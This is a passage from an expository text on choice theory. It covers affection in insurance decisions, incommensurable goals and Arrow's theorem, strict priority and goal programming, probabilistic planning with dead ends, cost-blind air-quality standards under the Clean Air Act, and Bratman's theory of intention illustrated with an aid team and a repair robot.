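Evidence that people pursue goals other than money is clearer when experimenters fix the payout. *The Affection Effect in Insurance Decisions* (Hsee and Kunreuther, 2000) found that people are more willing to insure an object they have more affection for, even when the compensation is the same. People are also more willing to take the trouble to claim a fixed sum for a damaged object if they have more affection for it.

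In one of Krantz and Kunreuther's scenarios, you are shipping two vases that cost $200 each, packed so that either both break or neither does. You love one vase, which is worth $800 to you, while the other is worth only $200 to you. You can insure only one, for $12 if it is the vase you love or $10 if it is the other. Both policies pay the same amount in the same circumstances, yet 63.5 per cent of respondents chose the $12 policy. Krantz and Kunreuther suggest that the respondents wanted consolation if the loved vase broke, or wanted to show that they cared about it. A later study of warranties makes it harder to explain such choices by mistaken beliefs about risk. Its subjects were more willing to buy a warranty for an object they loved than for one they felt neutral about, even though they thought the loved object was less likely to need repair.

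People will even choose a plan that is financially dominated. Johnson, Hershey, Meszaros and Kunreuther offered people two disability policies. The first cost $1,000 and left the customer to pay the first $600 of any loss. The second cost $1,600, covered the whole loss, and refunded $600 if the customer made no claim. The total cost of either policy came to $1,000 without a claim and $1,600 with a claim of at least $600. The first was cheaper for smaller claims, and it let the customer earn interest on the extra $600 in the meantime. A majority chose the second, presumably because they liked the prospect of getting money back.

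### Would a richer utility function do as well?

Expected utility does badly with insurance if money is all that counts. Krantz and Kunreuther show this with a household whose utility from total assets A is 1 − e^(−A/100,000), a standard curve for someone averse to risk. The household faces a probability p of a loss L. The largest premium Q that it should accept satisfies

e^(Q/100,000) = 1 − p + p·e^(L/100,000).

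If the household has a 1-in-400 chance of losing a $200,000 house, its expected loss is $500, and it should pay up to about $1,585 for insurance. For a $100,000 house, the expected loss is $250, and the household should pay at most about $429, or 1.7 times the expected loss. Insurers commonly charge at least twice the expected loss, so the household should leave the cheaper house uninsured. To cover a 1-in-20 chance of losing $1,000, it should pay at most $50.24, which is 24 cents more than the expected loss. People regularly pay much more than the expected loss for such cover, and wealthy people insure possessions worth far less than a house.

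A utility theorist can respond by adding attributes. If peace of mind has utility, paying extra to insure against a small loss can be worthwhile. If insuring the vase you love gives you $3 worth of satisfaction, paying $2 extra for the insurance maximises your utility. To explain the cancelled policies, the theorist also has to make the utility of peace of mind depend on how long ago the last flood was, which the mathematics allows. The plan/goal model makes the same adjustment when it lowers the value of avoiding anxiety. In both cases the researcher chooses the numbers after seeing what people did. The insurance findings are therefore good evidence that people care about more than money, but they don't count against a utility function that includes the other things people care about.

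Krantz and Kunreuther concede that a utility function may describe stable goals well enough, but they object that many goals are not stable and that the plans on offer can create goals. Their example is flight insurance, which cost $25 to $50 for $500,000 of cover on a single flight when they were writing. A general accident policy gave the same cover on any commercial carrier, among other benefits, for about $12 a month. They think that few people would buy flight insurance at a grocery store, but that at an airport the wish to calm one's nerves, or to do something for the family, is much stronger. A utility function that included the place of sale as an attribute would fit the purchases, but it would no longer describe a preference that stays the same wherever the traveller shops.

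Cycles would be more damaging to utility theory. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in the same setting, no assignment of one number to each plan can reproduce those choices, however many attributes go into the number. Krantz and Kunreuther derive the insurance cycle from two plausible rules, but they do not show that insurance buyers follow those rules or report any buyer whose choices formed the cycle. Dellaert and colleagues expect models with explicit goals to predict choices better than models of utility over attributes, but they acknowledged in 2017 that this was "yet to be firmly established".

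### Walasek and Brown on the missing currency

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and argue that people have no common currency of value and compare options only with respect to some "covering value", such as teaching ability. Suppose a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62, meaning that 62 of her papers have at least 62 citations each, and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The university can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But according to Walasek and Brown, it cannot weigh the 22-point difference in h-index against the 3-point difference in teaching score, because there is no higher value, such as "academic quality", on which to measure both.

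Trade-offs are still possible within one covering value. Walasek and Brown imagine that raising a lecturer's extraversion by one standard deviation improves teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, while the same rise in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. One unit of extraversion is therefore worth 1.75 units of conscientiousness for teaching. The rate would be different for research, and they hold that no further rate connects teaching and research.

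From this they infer that people often need no more than rankings. If you cannot weigh a difference in research against a difference in teaching, you gain little by knowing how large each difference is. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 then limits what you can do with the rankings. Arrow was concerned with voters. He asked for a method that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. The method had to put x above y whenever every voter did. Its ranking of x and y could depend only on how the voters ranked those two, and not on what they thought of z. And no single voter could be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others want. Arrow proved that no method meets all these conditions. (Walasek and Brown describe the last condition as giving every vote the same weight, which is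 a stronger requirement.)

Arrow's proof also applies when one person's goals take the place of the voters. If each goal gives a ranking of the available plans, no rule meeting Arrow's conditions can always combine those rankings into a consistent order. The three insurance plans are an example, and Walasek and Brown construct the same cycle with three apartments ranked on location, rent and size. One way to stay consistent is to let a single goal be the dictator, as strict priority does.

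They also show how an option that nobody chooses can change the result. Their example has three apartments and seven criteria, some of which put the apartments in the same order:

| Criteria | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, facilities and lighting | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
| Rent and parking | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 |
| Size and decoration | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |

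Apartment 1 comes first on three criteria and each of the others on two, so it looks like the best choice. But if someone else rents Apartment 2, Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on four of the seven criteria. Experimenters often find such reversals, and Walasek and Brown think we should expect them from people who have only rankings to work with.

But someone without a common currency may know more than rankings. A threshold uses the level a plan reaches on each goal, which is information that Arrow's theorem does not cover. If the aid team counts how many of its three targets each plan meets, E scores three and the others score two. Each plan's count depends on that plan alone, so the counts cannot form a cycle, and removing one plan cannot reorder the rest. However, counting treats all the targets as equal, which is a crude exchange rate. Walasek and Brown accept that the theorem loses its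 force if people can use more than ranks, and they leave the question of how far people can do so to future research.

Their evidence that people lack a common currency for comparing goals is indirect because, as they say, it is difficult to prove a negative. They argue that puzzling behaviour is easier to explain without assuming such a currency. For example, what people will pay to relieve pain depends strongly on how much money they have available, which would be odd if they could simply look up the value of the pain. Utility theory would predict some dependence, though, because a dollar matters less to someone who has more of them. In experiments by Deparis and colleagues, participants chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre, and some were allowed to answer that they could not compare the two. Those participants gave this answer almost 20 per cent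 of the time, mostly where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. This is a good reason not to treat every apparent tie as a real one, but it does not show whether the participants lacked a common scale or merely found it hard to use.

The most direct evidence for a common currency comes from neuroscience. Activity in the same few brain regions rises with the value of money, smells, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. Walasek and Brown reply that these regions could be tracking how well an option serves whichever covering value matters at the time. They also point out that someone who considers only the attribute that varies most between the options can make nearly the same choices as someone who maximises utility, so brain activity that correlates with utility does not show that the brain computes it.

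The psychologist Jonathan Baron raised a simpler objection in 1988. He imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise the chance of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept it without hesitation, which suggests to Baron that she can weigh the two risks. Walasek and Brown answer that she might be following a rule that involves no weighing, and a threshold such as "ignore risks below one in 10,000" would lead her to accept. One could test this by raising the risk of miscarriage until she refuses, then repeating the question with a milder infection. With a fixed threshold, she would refuse at the same risk of miscarriage both times. If she refuses at a lower risk when the infection is milder, as most people probably would, she is trading one risk against the other, at least roughly.

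Walasek and Brown list Krantz and Kunreuther among the theorists who let people trade goals off against each other. That description fits the weighted sum, but not counting goals or using thresholds. The two papers also differ in scope, because Walasek and Brown set aside choices between gambles, which include the insurance decisions that Krantz and Kunreuther study.

### From describing choices to advising on them

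Even if people do count goals or follow thresholds, that doesn't mean they should. A theory of choice is supposed to guide choices as well as describe them, and some of the goals in the insurance examples make poor guides. An adviser who accepts "avoid regret" as a goal has to rely on the client to predict how much regret she will feel, and people are often bad at predicting their feelings.

Krantz and Kunreuther reject the usual division of labour, in which utility theorists define what is rational and psychologists record how people fall short of it. Since they think people sometimes construct their preferences on the spot, they deny that maximising utility is the only rational way to choose. They want to revise principles of choice and considered judgements about particular cases in light of each other until the two agree, a process that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium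 when he applied it to justice. They admit that decision theorists still have a lot of thinking to do to reach that agreement.

In the meantime, much of their advice consists of questions. An adviser whose client wants to cancel a flood policy might ask how much the feeling that she has wasted her premiums is influencing her, and whether protection from catastrophe would justify the cost. The client could answer both questions carefully and still not know what to do, because answering them doesn't rank the options.

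Some of the advice is firmer and gives money a special role. Suppose a homeowner pays $80 a year to lower her insurance deductible, the part of a loss she must bear herself, from $500 to $250. People in her position make a claim large enough for the lower deductible to matter about once in 25 years, so the extra cover returns at most $10 a year on average. The cost seems trivial when stated as less than $2 a week but considerable when stated as $800 over ten years. Krantz and Kunreuther give her about a 1 in 100,000 chance of collecting the extra $250 at least three times in those ten years, and so roughly breaking even. Their own figures imply a chance closer to 1 in 160, but the extra cover is a poor buy either way. They recommend looking at costs over longer periods because most people would then make choices that leave them better off financially. However, the plan/goal model gives no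 reason to rank financial gain above peace of mind.

They do allow exceptions. A couple renting a car can pay $2 a day to avoid a possible bill of $1,000, when the daily chance of an accident is well below 1 in 500. The wife knows the insurance is a bad bet, but her husband will worry without it. Krantz and Kunreuther expect her to decide that $2 a day is a small price for his peace of mind and a harmonious holiday. To decide this, she has to compare dollars with harmony, and she would presumably decide differently at $200 a day.

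## Strict priority: the goal first, the cost afterwards

The wife in the car-rental example could rank harmony above money instead of weighing one against the other. She would then buy the insurance as readily at $200 a day as at $2, and the price would matter only if two policies calmed her husband equally well.

This rule is strict priority: a lower goal counts only between plans that tie on every higher goal. Mathematicians call it lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words in the same way. "Azure" comes before "baby" because A comes before B, and the later letters make no difference. To apply the rule to plans, write each plan's results as a list (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), with the most important result first and higher numbers better. Plan x ranks above plan y if, for some position k,

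xₖ > yₖ, and xᵢ = yᵢ for every i < k.

In other words, the first position at which the two lists differ decides the matter.

### The aid team with its goals in order

Suppose the aid team ranks the promised return (H) first, then the vaccines (V), then the pump (W), and cost last. A goal scores 1 if the plan achieves it and 0 if not. Cost has a minus sign because less is better.

| Plan | H | V | W | Cost |
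|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −100 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −300 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | −450 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | −600 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | −5,000 |

Plans A, B and E get the team home by 18:00. Of these, only A and E deliver the vaccines, and only E also repairs the pump. The team therefore chooses E, the helicopter plan, whatever it costs, as it did when it looked at goals alone. Cost decides only between C and D, which tie on all three goals.

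A spending limit of $1,000 rules out E, so the team chooses A, which costs $100 and leaves the pump broken. The team would still choose A with a limit of $4,999 but would switch to E at $5,000, so raising the limit by one dollar would raise its spending by $4,900. The limit works like an extra goal at the top of the list, and among plans within the limit, cost only breaks ties.

Once the helicopter is out, the order of the goals determines the result. Three goals have six possible orders, and plans A, B and C each win under two of them, so the team has to be sure of its order. Strict priority is also more demanding than it may look. With H first, staying at base all afternoon, which keeps the promise, ranks above Plan C, which breaks it. A team that finds this absurd does not put the promise strictly above the vaccines. It may only think that the promise matters more than the pump, or that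 a short delay matters less than a long one.

### Why some strict priorities have no utility function

It is easy to write a utility function for the team's ranking. If c is a plan's cost in dollars, one such function is

u = 4H + 2V + W − c/(c + 1).

The weights 4, 2 and 1 ensure that a higher goal outweighs all the lower ones together. The last term is always less than 1, so no cost can outweigh even the pump. Plan E scores just over 6 and Plan A just over 5.

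This works because each goal has only two levels. Debreu (1954) showed in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function* that it can fail when a higher-ranked good varies continuously. Suppose the team can deliver any real number of litres of water between 0 and 1,000. It always prefers to deliver more, however small the difference, and considers getting home on time only when the amounts are equal.

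Suppose some function u represented this ranking. For any amount of water w, being on time is better than being late, so there is a gap between u(w, late) and the higher number u(w, on time). For any larger amount w′, even a late return is better than a punctual one with w, so the whole gap for w′ lies above the gap for w. Since no two gaps overlap and every gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), we could give each amount of water a different fraction. All the fractions can be arranged in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can hold all the real numbers between 0 and 1,000. There are therefore too few fractions, so u cannot exist.

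The team's preferences are still complete and transitive, which is enough for a utility function to exist when the number of options is finite. But they are not continuous, meaning that a preference can suddenly reverse as the options change by smaller and smaller amounts. The team prefers a late return with an extra drop of water to an on-time return without it, however small the drop, but the preference reverses when the drop is gone.

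Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, responded by allowing utilities to be lists of real numbers compared in dictionary order, and showed that such lists can represent any transitive ordering of the alternatives. On this view, someone with strict priorities still has a utility function, so Debreu's result doesn't prove that strict priority is irrational. The result also doesn't apply to a team that measures water to the nearest millilitre, because there are then only finitely many amounts. It does rule out treating strict priority as a very high exchange rate. If a litre of water were worth a billion punctual returns, a small enough fraction of a drop would be worth less than one punctual return.

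### Goal programming

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to running organisations, use strict priority in a method called goal programming. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed it from a study of executive pay that they published with Robert Ferguson in 1955, and they named it in a 1961 textbook. Ordinary linear programming maximises one quantity within fixed limits and has no solution if the limits conflict. Goal programming turns some of the limits into targets, which a plan may miss, and measures how far the plan misses them.

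Each target gets two deviation variables, n for the shortfall and p for the excess. Neither can be negative, and they satisfy

amount achieved + n − p = target.

Suppose an aid team is planning a week's work. It can vaccinate 20 people an hour, and it needs five hours to repair a pump. It wants to work at most 40 hours, vaccinate 600 people and repair four pumps. If it spends x hours on vaccination and y hours on pumps, the three equations are

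x + y + n₁ − p₁ = 40 (hours),

20x + n₂ − p₂ = 600 (people),

y/5 + n₃ − p₃ = 4 (pumps).

The team wants to avoid overtime (p₁), a shortfall in people vaccinated (n₂) and a shortfall in pumps (n₃). It can't avoid all three, because 600 vaccinations take 30 hours and four pumps take 20.

In the strict-priority version, the team minimises one deviation at a time. If hours come first, it can keep overtime at zero, so x + y must not exceed 40 from then on. It next minimises the shortfall in vaccinations, which it can bring to zero by spending at least 30 hours on them. That leaves at most ten hours for the pumps. The solution is x = 30 and y = 10, with 600 people vaccinated and two pumps repaired.

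Now suppose the team adds a fourth priority, such as training three local nurses. This doesn't change the plan, because the first three priorities have left only one option. If the team had set its target for hours at 30, the vaccinations would have used all 30 hours, and even the pumps would have had no influence. Critics of the method point out that lower priorities often have no effect on the answer. A manager may believe that ten goals shaped the plan when only the first three did.

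Users of goal programming reply that the fault lies in how people set up the problem. They recommend having only a few priority levels, putting several goals on the same level, and avoiding targets so ambitious that the first goals use up all the resources. They also recommend solving the problem again with a different order or different targets. The advice is sensible, but goals on the same level need some other rule to settle conflicts between them, usually a weighted sum.

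The weighted version drops the priorities and minimises all the deviations together:

w₁·p₁ + w₂·n₂ + w₃·n₃.

If every weight is 1, the best plan is again 30 hours of vaccination and 10 of pump repair, with a total deviation of 2 for the two unrepaired pumps. But suppose the team counts vaccinations in thousands, so that its target is 0.6 instead of 600. An hour of vaccination now reduces the total deviation by only 0.02, while an hour of pump repair reduces it by 0.2. This change of units alone makes the best plan 20 hours of each, which repairs all four pumps and leaves 200 people unvaccinated.

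With equal weights, the first calculation treated one missing pump as being as bad as one unvaccinated person, and the second treated it as being as bad as 1,000 unvaccinated people. Practitioners often rescale the deviations, for example by dividing each by its target, which here would give a third answer, with ten hours of overtime. They also reply that weights are meant to express the decision maker's judgement, which can be rough. Five hours of work can repair one pump or vaccinate 100 people, so if overtime is ruled out, the team only has to decide whether a pump is worth more or less than 100 vaccinations. That is easier than setting an exact exchange rate, but it is still a judgement about one. The weighted version is effectively a utility function, although it gives no credit for exceeding a target.

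### When success is uncertain

So far, every plan has had a known result. If a plan may fail, "the goal first" could mean choosing the plan with the best chance of reaching the goal, and "the cost afterwards" could mean choosing the one with the lowest cost among plans with equal chances. *Utility-Based Planning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) compares the main rules planners use and examines when each agrees with expected utility.

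Maximising the probability of success agrees with it if actions cost nothing and only success or failure matters. Suppose success has utility r and failure has a lower utility s. A plan that succeeds with probability p then has an expected utility of

p·r + (1 − p)·s = s + p·(r − s),

which is highest when p is highest. The sizes of r and s make no difference, so nobody has to estimate them. Once actions have costs that matter, this argument no longer applies.

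If several plans are sure to succeed, a planner can choose the one with the lowest expected cost. This agrees with expected utility if the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average cost. Koenig and Simmons give an example in which the average is a poor guide. A robot has to find a coffee pot faster than its competitors, and its designer doesn't care whether it comes second or last. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cautious plan always takes ten minutes, while a bold one takes six or sixteen with equal probability, for an average of eleven. If the fastest rival takes eight minutes, the cautious plan is certain to lose despite its lower average time.

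*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) describes a rule that fits the robot better, which is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal within a fixed limit of time or cost. The paper recommends this rule to risk-averse agents, but whether it leads to caution depends on the limit. The rule selects the robot's cautious plan when the limit is twelve minutes and the bold one when it is eight.

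Other planners use a probability threshold, as Buridan does. In *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, Goldman and Boddy (1994) look for a plan that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. They took the idea from engineers of risky systems, who specify a maximum failure rate when they find it impractical or undesirable to write down utilities. The threshold also saves computation, because the planner can ignore unlikely branches once the rest of the plan meets it. Goldman and Boddy call maximising expected utility "in an ideal sense, the Right Thing" and regard the threshold as a practical compromise.

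A threshold removes the need for utilities, but it still requires good probabilities. In one of Goldman and Boddy's examples, a skier can drive to either of two resorts. There is a 0.1 chance of a blizzard, in which each road is clear with probability 0.1. Without a blizzard, each is clear with probability 0.999. Averaged over the weather, a road is clear with probability 0.909. The skier plans to try one road and, if it is blocked, the other. A planner that treats the roads as independent would put the chance that both are blocked at 0.091 × 0.091, or about 0.008, and the chance of success at 0.992. But a blizzard tends to block both roads, so the chance that both are blocked is actually about 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.919. If ε is 0.05, assuming independence leads the skier to accept a plan that falls short of the threshold. Goldman and Boddy suggest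 that a better plan, for a skier with enough money, is to listen to the radio first and fly to Switzerland if there is a blizzard.

### When failure is permanent

A planner that minimises expected cost usually assumes that the agent keeps acting until it reaches the goal. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds with probability 0.98, and the agent can try again after each failure, the expected cost is 10/0.98, or about $10.20. This calculation does not hold if the agent can enter a dead end, a state from which it cannot reach the goal. In this model, an agent in a dead end goes on paying for actions for ever, so its total cost is infinite. Even a 0.01 chance of this makes the expected cost infinite. If every plan carries such a chance, they all have the same expected cost and the planner cannot choose between them.

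*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) offers two solutions. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities.) The paper illustrates the first with a music fan who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get her there. An ordinary flight is much cheaper, but she might miss her connection. Missing the concert would be bad, but only to a limited degree, so she can assign failure a finite penalty D and minimise the total expected cost. With a moderate D, she takes the ordinary flight.

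Adding a penalty D for failure can make a position with some chance of success score worse than one with none. Suppose D is $1,000 and the agent can pay $10.01 for a 0.01 chance of success. Its expected cost is $10.01 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,000.01, compared with $1,000 for a position with no chance. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent give up and pay D whenever continuing would cost at least as much on average.

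Their example for the second approach is a team of climbers planning an ascent of Everest. The climbers may regard the price of their lives as infinite, and no route is perfectly safe. Here Kolobov and colleagues maximise the probability of reaching the goal and use expected cost only to choose between policies that tie on it. (A policy is a plan that specifies an action for every state the agent may reach.) The calculation has two stages. The planner first finds the highest probability of success from each state s, written P*(s). This is 1 for a goal state, and for other states it satisfies

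P*(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′)·P*(s′),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over every possible next state s′. The planner then discards every action that would lower the chance of success and looks for the cheapest policy among those that remain.

The two approaches agree if the penalty is high enough. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. With a penalty of 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the two actions tie. With any higher penalty the planner chooses the certain one, as it does under strict priority. Kolobov and colleagues state a theorem that every such problem has a finite penalty above which the two approaches recommend the same policies. In their tests on 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 always gave the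 strict-priority answer, at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty in advance, but say it is usually easy to guess.

The theorem depends on how planners count the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a coast road and a hill road each get the vaccines through half the time. The coast road costs $10 if the delivery succeeds and $1,000 if it fails, because the team spends that much before the attempt becomes hopeless. The hill road costs $20 either way. Kolobov and colleagues break ties by the cost of successful attempts alone, so they would choose the coast road. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes another criterion, which also counts what the agent spends on a failed attempt until the goal is out of reach. On that criterion the coast road costs $505 on average, so the team should take the hill road. Penalising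 failure would also favour the hill road, whatever the size of the penalty, because both roads fail equally often. Putting the goal first and penalising failure are therefore sure to agree only if the tie-break includes the cost of failed attempts.

### A 0.99 chance for $10,000

The team has two plans for delivering the vaccines. One costs $10,000 and succeeds with probability 0.99, and the other costs $10 and succeeds with probability 0.98. The team pays whether or not the plan succeeds, and failure is permanent unless otherwise noted in the table.

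| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest probability, then lowest cost | $10,000 plan |
| Lowest expected cost until success | none, since both costs are infinite |
| The same, if the team can keep trying | $10 plan ($10.20 against $10,101) |
| Probability of at least 0.95, then lowest cost | $10 plan |
| Probability of at least 0.985, then lowest cost | $10,000 plan |
| Lowest cost including a penalty D for failure | $10 plan if D is below $999,000 |

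The last figure comes from setting 10,000 + 0.01·D equal to 10 + 0.02·D. Under strict priority, the team pays $9,990 for an extra 0.01 chance of success, as if a failed delivery were a loss of at least $999,000. That may be reasonable if the vaccines would stop an epidemic, but it wastes a lot of money on a routine delivery. With $10,000, the team could use the cheap plan for 1,000 such deliveries and expect 980 to succeed.

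The price that strict priority implies for failure rises as the difference in probability between the plans shrinks. If the expensive plan succeeded with probability 0.9801, the team would pay $9,990 for an extra 0.0001, and the implied price of failure would be $99.9 million instead of $999,000. Debreu's result applies here because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. A large enough penalty can reproduce strict priority in a problem with a finite number of plans, but no single penalty can do so for every pair of plans.

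Someone might defend the rule by treating 0.98 and 0.99 as a tie, on the grounds that nobody can estimate a probability to within 0.01. The team would then take the cheap plan, which is a better answer here, but treating close probabilities as ties can produce a cycle. Suppose the team treats probabilities as tied if they differ by less than 0.02, and has three plans.

| Plan | Chance of success | Cost |
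|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99 | $10,000 |
| Y | 0.975 | $1,000 |
| Z | 0.96 | $10 |

Y beats X because they tie on probability and Y is cheaper. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because its probability is 0.03 higher, so the preferences form a cycle. A fixed threshold avoids the cycle, since each plan passes or fails independently of the others. But with a threshold of 0.98, a $10 plan with a 0.979 chance of success would lose to a $10,000 plan with a 0.98 chance. Other criteria trade the probability of success against cost directly, which requires putting a price on success.

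### Air-quality standards without costs

Laws sometimes require regulators to consider the goal and the cost at different stages. One example is the Clean Air Act, which was at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). The Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on certain pollutants at levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. Companies and several states sued, arguing among other things that the EPA should have considered the cost of the new limits.

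The Court held that the EPA may not consider the cost of implementation when it sets these standards. As Justice Antonin Scalia described the procedure, the agency finds the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, lowers it to leave a margin of safety, and sets the standard there. The challengers argued that costs can themselves damage health, because a very strict standard might close whole industries and impoverish the people who depend on them. Scalia agreed that this was "unquestionably true", but he found that Congress had known it and had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act.

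The government considers cost when it decides how and when to meet the standard. The 1970 version of the Act let the EPA waive a deadline for a factory or power station if adequate controls were unavailable and its continued operation was essential to public health or welfare. Emission rules for new industrial sources had to take into account the cost of the technology. New standards for cars could take effect only after enough time to develop the technology, with "appropriate consideration" of the cost of meeting them within that time. Cost therefore cannot weaken the air-quality standard, but it can delay when the air meets it, so health does not have strict priority in the process as a whole.

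The ban on considering cost does not fix the exact limit, so the EPA still has to judge how much risk to accept, and it must do so on grounds of health. The Court also rejected a claim that the Act gave the agency too much discretion, holding that a statute need not specify how much of a harm is too much. Sunstein (2001), in *Regulating Risks after ATA*, agrees with the Court's reading of the provision. He adds that the decision left in place earlier rulings that let agencies consider costs unless Congress expressly forbids it, so the air-quality standards are an exception to a more general rule.

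The exception survived a challenge in 2026. In 2024, the EPA had lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, estimating that this would prevent 4,500 premature deaths. As AP (2026) reported, 25 states and many business groups sued, and under President Trump the EPA asked the court to strike down its own rule, partly because the agency had not considered costs to businesses. In June 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously refused. According to The Coffman Chronicle's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid to Abandon Biden Soot Pollution Rule*, the judges held that weighing cost and attainability would conflict with binding precedent.

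The stricter limit remains in force, but litigation over its implementation continues (Lawrence, 2026, *EPA's tougher soot standard upheld in court*). The government has yet to designate the areas that violate it. The deadline for doing so is 2027 (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*). States will then have to plan how to reduce pollution in those areas, and when they do, they can compare the costs of different ways to meet the limit.

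## Time and commitments already made

Once the EPA has set an air-quality limit, state officials plan how to meet it without asking each week whether it should be higher. People often treat their own decisions the same way. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon works out how to get there and doesn't keep asking whether to go. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on this pattern in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that adopting a plan settles a question and that later reasoning starts from the answer.

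### What an intention does

Bratman holds that an agent who has formed an intention tends not to reconsider it, has to find the means to carry it out, and rules out options incompatible with it. The tendency not to reconsider matters because thinking takes time. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) note that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the deliberation. If the aid team is still undecided after 13:00, the helicopter plan, E, can no longer get everyone home by 18:00. Plan B is no longer an option after 14:00, nor is Plan A after 15:00.

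The details that a plan leaves open, such as the aid team's choice of road, become problems for the agent to solve. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today still has to get it from a library or a bookshop. She can think about that problem instead of everything else she might do with the day. Bratman and colleagues require her to fill in the plan by the time she needs the details, but not earlier, because nobody knows enough about the future to make very detailed plans worthwhile.

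An agent's plans must also be consistent, meaning that she could carry out all of them if her beliefs were true. A plan to spend all your cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to buy a book with cash, but consistent with a plan to buy the book somehow, because you may pay by card. Desires don't have to be consistent, so you can want to attend two weddings on the same afternoon even though you can't sensibly plan to attend both.

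Bratman does not treat an adopted plan as one more consideration to weigh. If he did, a stronger consideration could outweigh the plan, so the agent would have to weigh everything again whenever a new option turned up, and the plan would save no work. Weights also would not explain why plans must be consistent, since you cannot attend two weddings held at the same time, however strong your reasons for attending each.

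### From options to intentions

The 1988 paper turns this theory into a design for an agent with limited time to think. The agent has beliefs, desires and adopted plans. It also has a library of recipes, which are beliefs about which actions would produce which results.

The agent's options come from two sources. A "means-end reasoner" takes an unfinished plan and proposes ways to complete it, such as going to the library or the bookshop. An "opportunity analyser" proposes options in response to changes in the agent's surroundings, which may bring unexpected chances or threats.

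Each option then goes through a compatibility filter, which compares it with the plans the agent has already adopted. The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking only whether an option overlaps in time or place with an intended action, which a computer can often do quickly. They accept that a fast filter may be "leaky", letting through some incompatible options, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

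If several options survive, the agent weighs them against each other and adds the best one to its plans. The design limits how many options the agent has to weigh.

A second mechanism, the filter override, works alongside the filter and contains the conditions under which the agent will reconsider a plan. If an option that conflicts with a plan meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the plan and weighs it against the option. The agent may still keep the plan. If the option meets none of the conditions, the agent stops considering it.

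### The aid team's promise

Suppose the aid team intends to keep its promise. The filter allows plans A, B and E, without ranking them, and blocks C and D, which would bring the team home at 21:00 and 22:00. If the team's override covers danger to life, a call from a clinic whose patients are falling ill from dirty water would bring Plan C back into consideration. The team would then have to weigh the patients' need against the promise without using the filter.

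The promise has a different effect if the team treats it as a goal or as a cost.

| How the team treats the promise | What happens to Plan C |
|---|---|
| As a filter | The team ignores it unless the override applies |
| As one goal among three | It ties with A and B, at two goals each |
| As a cost of breaking it | It beats A if the cost is below $350 |

At the invented prices used earlier, and with no value assigned to the promise, Plan C scores $2,100 and Plan A $1,750, a difference of $350. If breaking the promise costs $349, the team breaks it for a net gain of one dollar. The cost could also rise with each hour of lateness, whereas the filter blocks every late return.

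A filter and strict priority for the promise both put plans A, B and E ahead of C. But strict priority ranks results, so the order in which the team makes its decisions is irrelevant. Under a filter, the same options, valued in the same way, can lead to different plans depending on which commitment came first. If the team had first settled on doing both jobs by road and then received a request to be home by 18:00, the filter would have blocked the request. An override reduces this dependence on order, but only for options that trigger it.

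### When reconsidering pays

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders a plan because of an incompatible option, and bold when it carries on without reconsidering. Their example is Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a blank screen and brings a new display tube, expecting to replace the old one. The table lists six things that could happen when she arrives.

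| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, then turns it up | Yes, it saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, then repairs it | No, repair is only slightly better and the thinking delays her next job |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | No, she has thought for nothing |
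| A spare tube, worse than hers | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better than hers, and an easy comparison | Carries on | No, a little thought would have paid |
| A spare tube, slightly better than hers, but thinking would displace important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse tube, although she would have chosen the better one if she had thought about it. Bratman and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, because stopping to think and then switching would have been worse than carrying on.

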